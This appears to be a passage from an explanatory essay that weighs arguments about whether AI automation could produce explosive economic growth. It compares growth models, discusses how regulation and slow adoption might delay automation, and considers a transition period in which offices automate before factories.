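*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models economic growth as limited by "weak links", the tasks that hold up all the others. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth still does not explode until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti describe these numbers as preliminary.

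Binder replies that people freed from other work can do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At 1.2 years per doubling, that would take about five years, during which engineers could try to automate the remaining tasks. An economy can also build factories without automating many services, such as babysitting and legal work.

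This works only if the freed workers can do the remaining job. Suppose the last task left for people is diagnosing faults in machine tools, which occupies 5 percent of workers, and only a tenth of the others could learn it. Then 14.5 percent of the workforce could do it, and production could grow only about threefold before it ran short of people who can diagnose faults.

Other models give faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* simulates an economy whose growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Trammell and Korinek review the theory and conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, even without automating research. So economists can accept most of Binder's reasoning about a fully automated economy while doubting that one will exist soon.

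The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, while most economists forecast GDP, which weights each product by how much people spend on it. Output of steel and robots could therefore grow much faster than GDP. If automated goods doubled in quantity every year but became so cheap that they made up only 5 percent of spending, they would add about five percentage points to GDP growth.

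In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider annual economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but argue that explosive economic growth also requires fast automation across the whole economy, no scarce physical inputs, and customers who keep spending on the products that machines make. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

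An economy that doubles in four to five years grows by 15 to 19 percent a year on average. Even if full automation arrived in time, growth during Binder's transition would therefore be close to the threshold in that bet.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, covers the widest range of growth rates, with three possible paths to 2030. In the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year.

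### Could slow adoption or regulation stop it?

New technologies usually take years to spread because companies have to reorganise around them. Binder thinks AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, since a company can give them tasks without reorganising first. Moll and Imas reject this comparison. It is weaker for robots than for software, because somebody has to build, deliver and maintain each machine, and few factories have yet found work for humanoids.

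Binder argues more broadly that slow adoption postpones growth but does not prevent it. Nobody knows whether fully capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years of delay make little difference to his argument, though they would matter a great deal to anyone planning for the next decade.

He makes a similar argument about regulation. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build next door, and if one country banned them, others would grow richer and more powerful. To work, a ban would have to cover nearly every country and last indefinitely. The chip industry's concentration weakens this argument somewhat, because a few governments could restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

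Milder rules would mainly affect new designs. Requiring a year of testing for each new robot design, as China's draft rules would for cars, would slow improvements, but factories could keep making the approved model. Slow building permits would do more to delay expanding production, because every new factory needs a permit.

### What happens if AI automates offices before factories?

AI is likely to do most office work before robots can do most factory work. The change has hardly shown up in American employment yet. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff find small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They think the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the latest models came out.

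In this interim, designs would become cheap, but the equipment and skilled workers needed to make the products would still be scarce. A company with ten times as many product ideas would send more orders to the same toolmakers and board factories, and the queues would grow. Owners of moulding machines, machine shops and power plants could charge more, and so could skilled workers such as electricians and toolmakers. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and thinks factory employment might grow during the investment boom. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which AI directs people who used to work in offices, would also take place during this period.

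Those workers would not all become productive at once. A former accountant taking advice from an AI through an earpiece could probably pack boxes within a day and assemble scanners within a few weeks. She would need much longer to learn to repair a mould, and she would have to live near a factory or be willing to move.

Countries with large industries would have an advantage in this period because they already own the machines that make machines. If production doubles every 1.2 years, a country with a third of its rival's industry needs a head start of about 1.9 years to catch up. A lead in AI could provide that head start, but only if the country could use its AI to build factories. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies, however,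 make nearly all of the world's humanoids and many of their parts.

Construction is also faster in China, where it takes six to nine months, compared with two years in most Western countries. Halving these times gives average delays of about four months and one year. In the simplified model, if two countries started with the same amount of industry and differed only in this delay, the faster builder would have about two and a half times as much industry as the other after six years.
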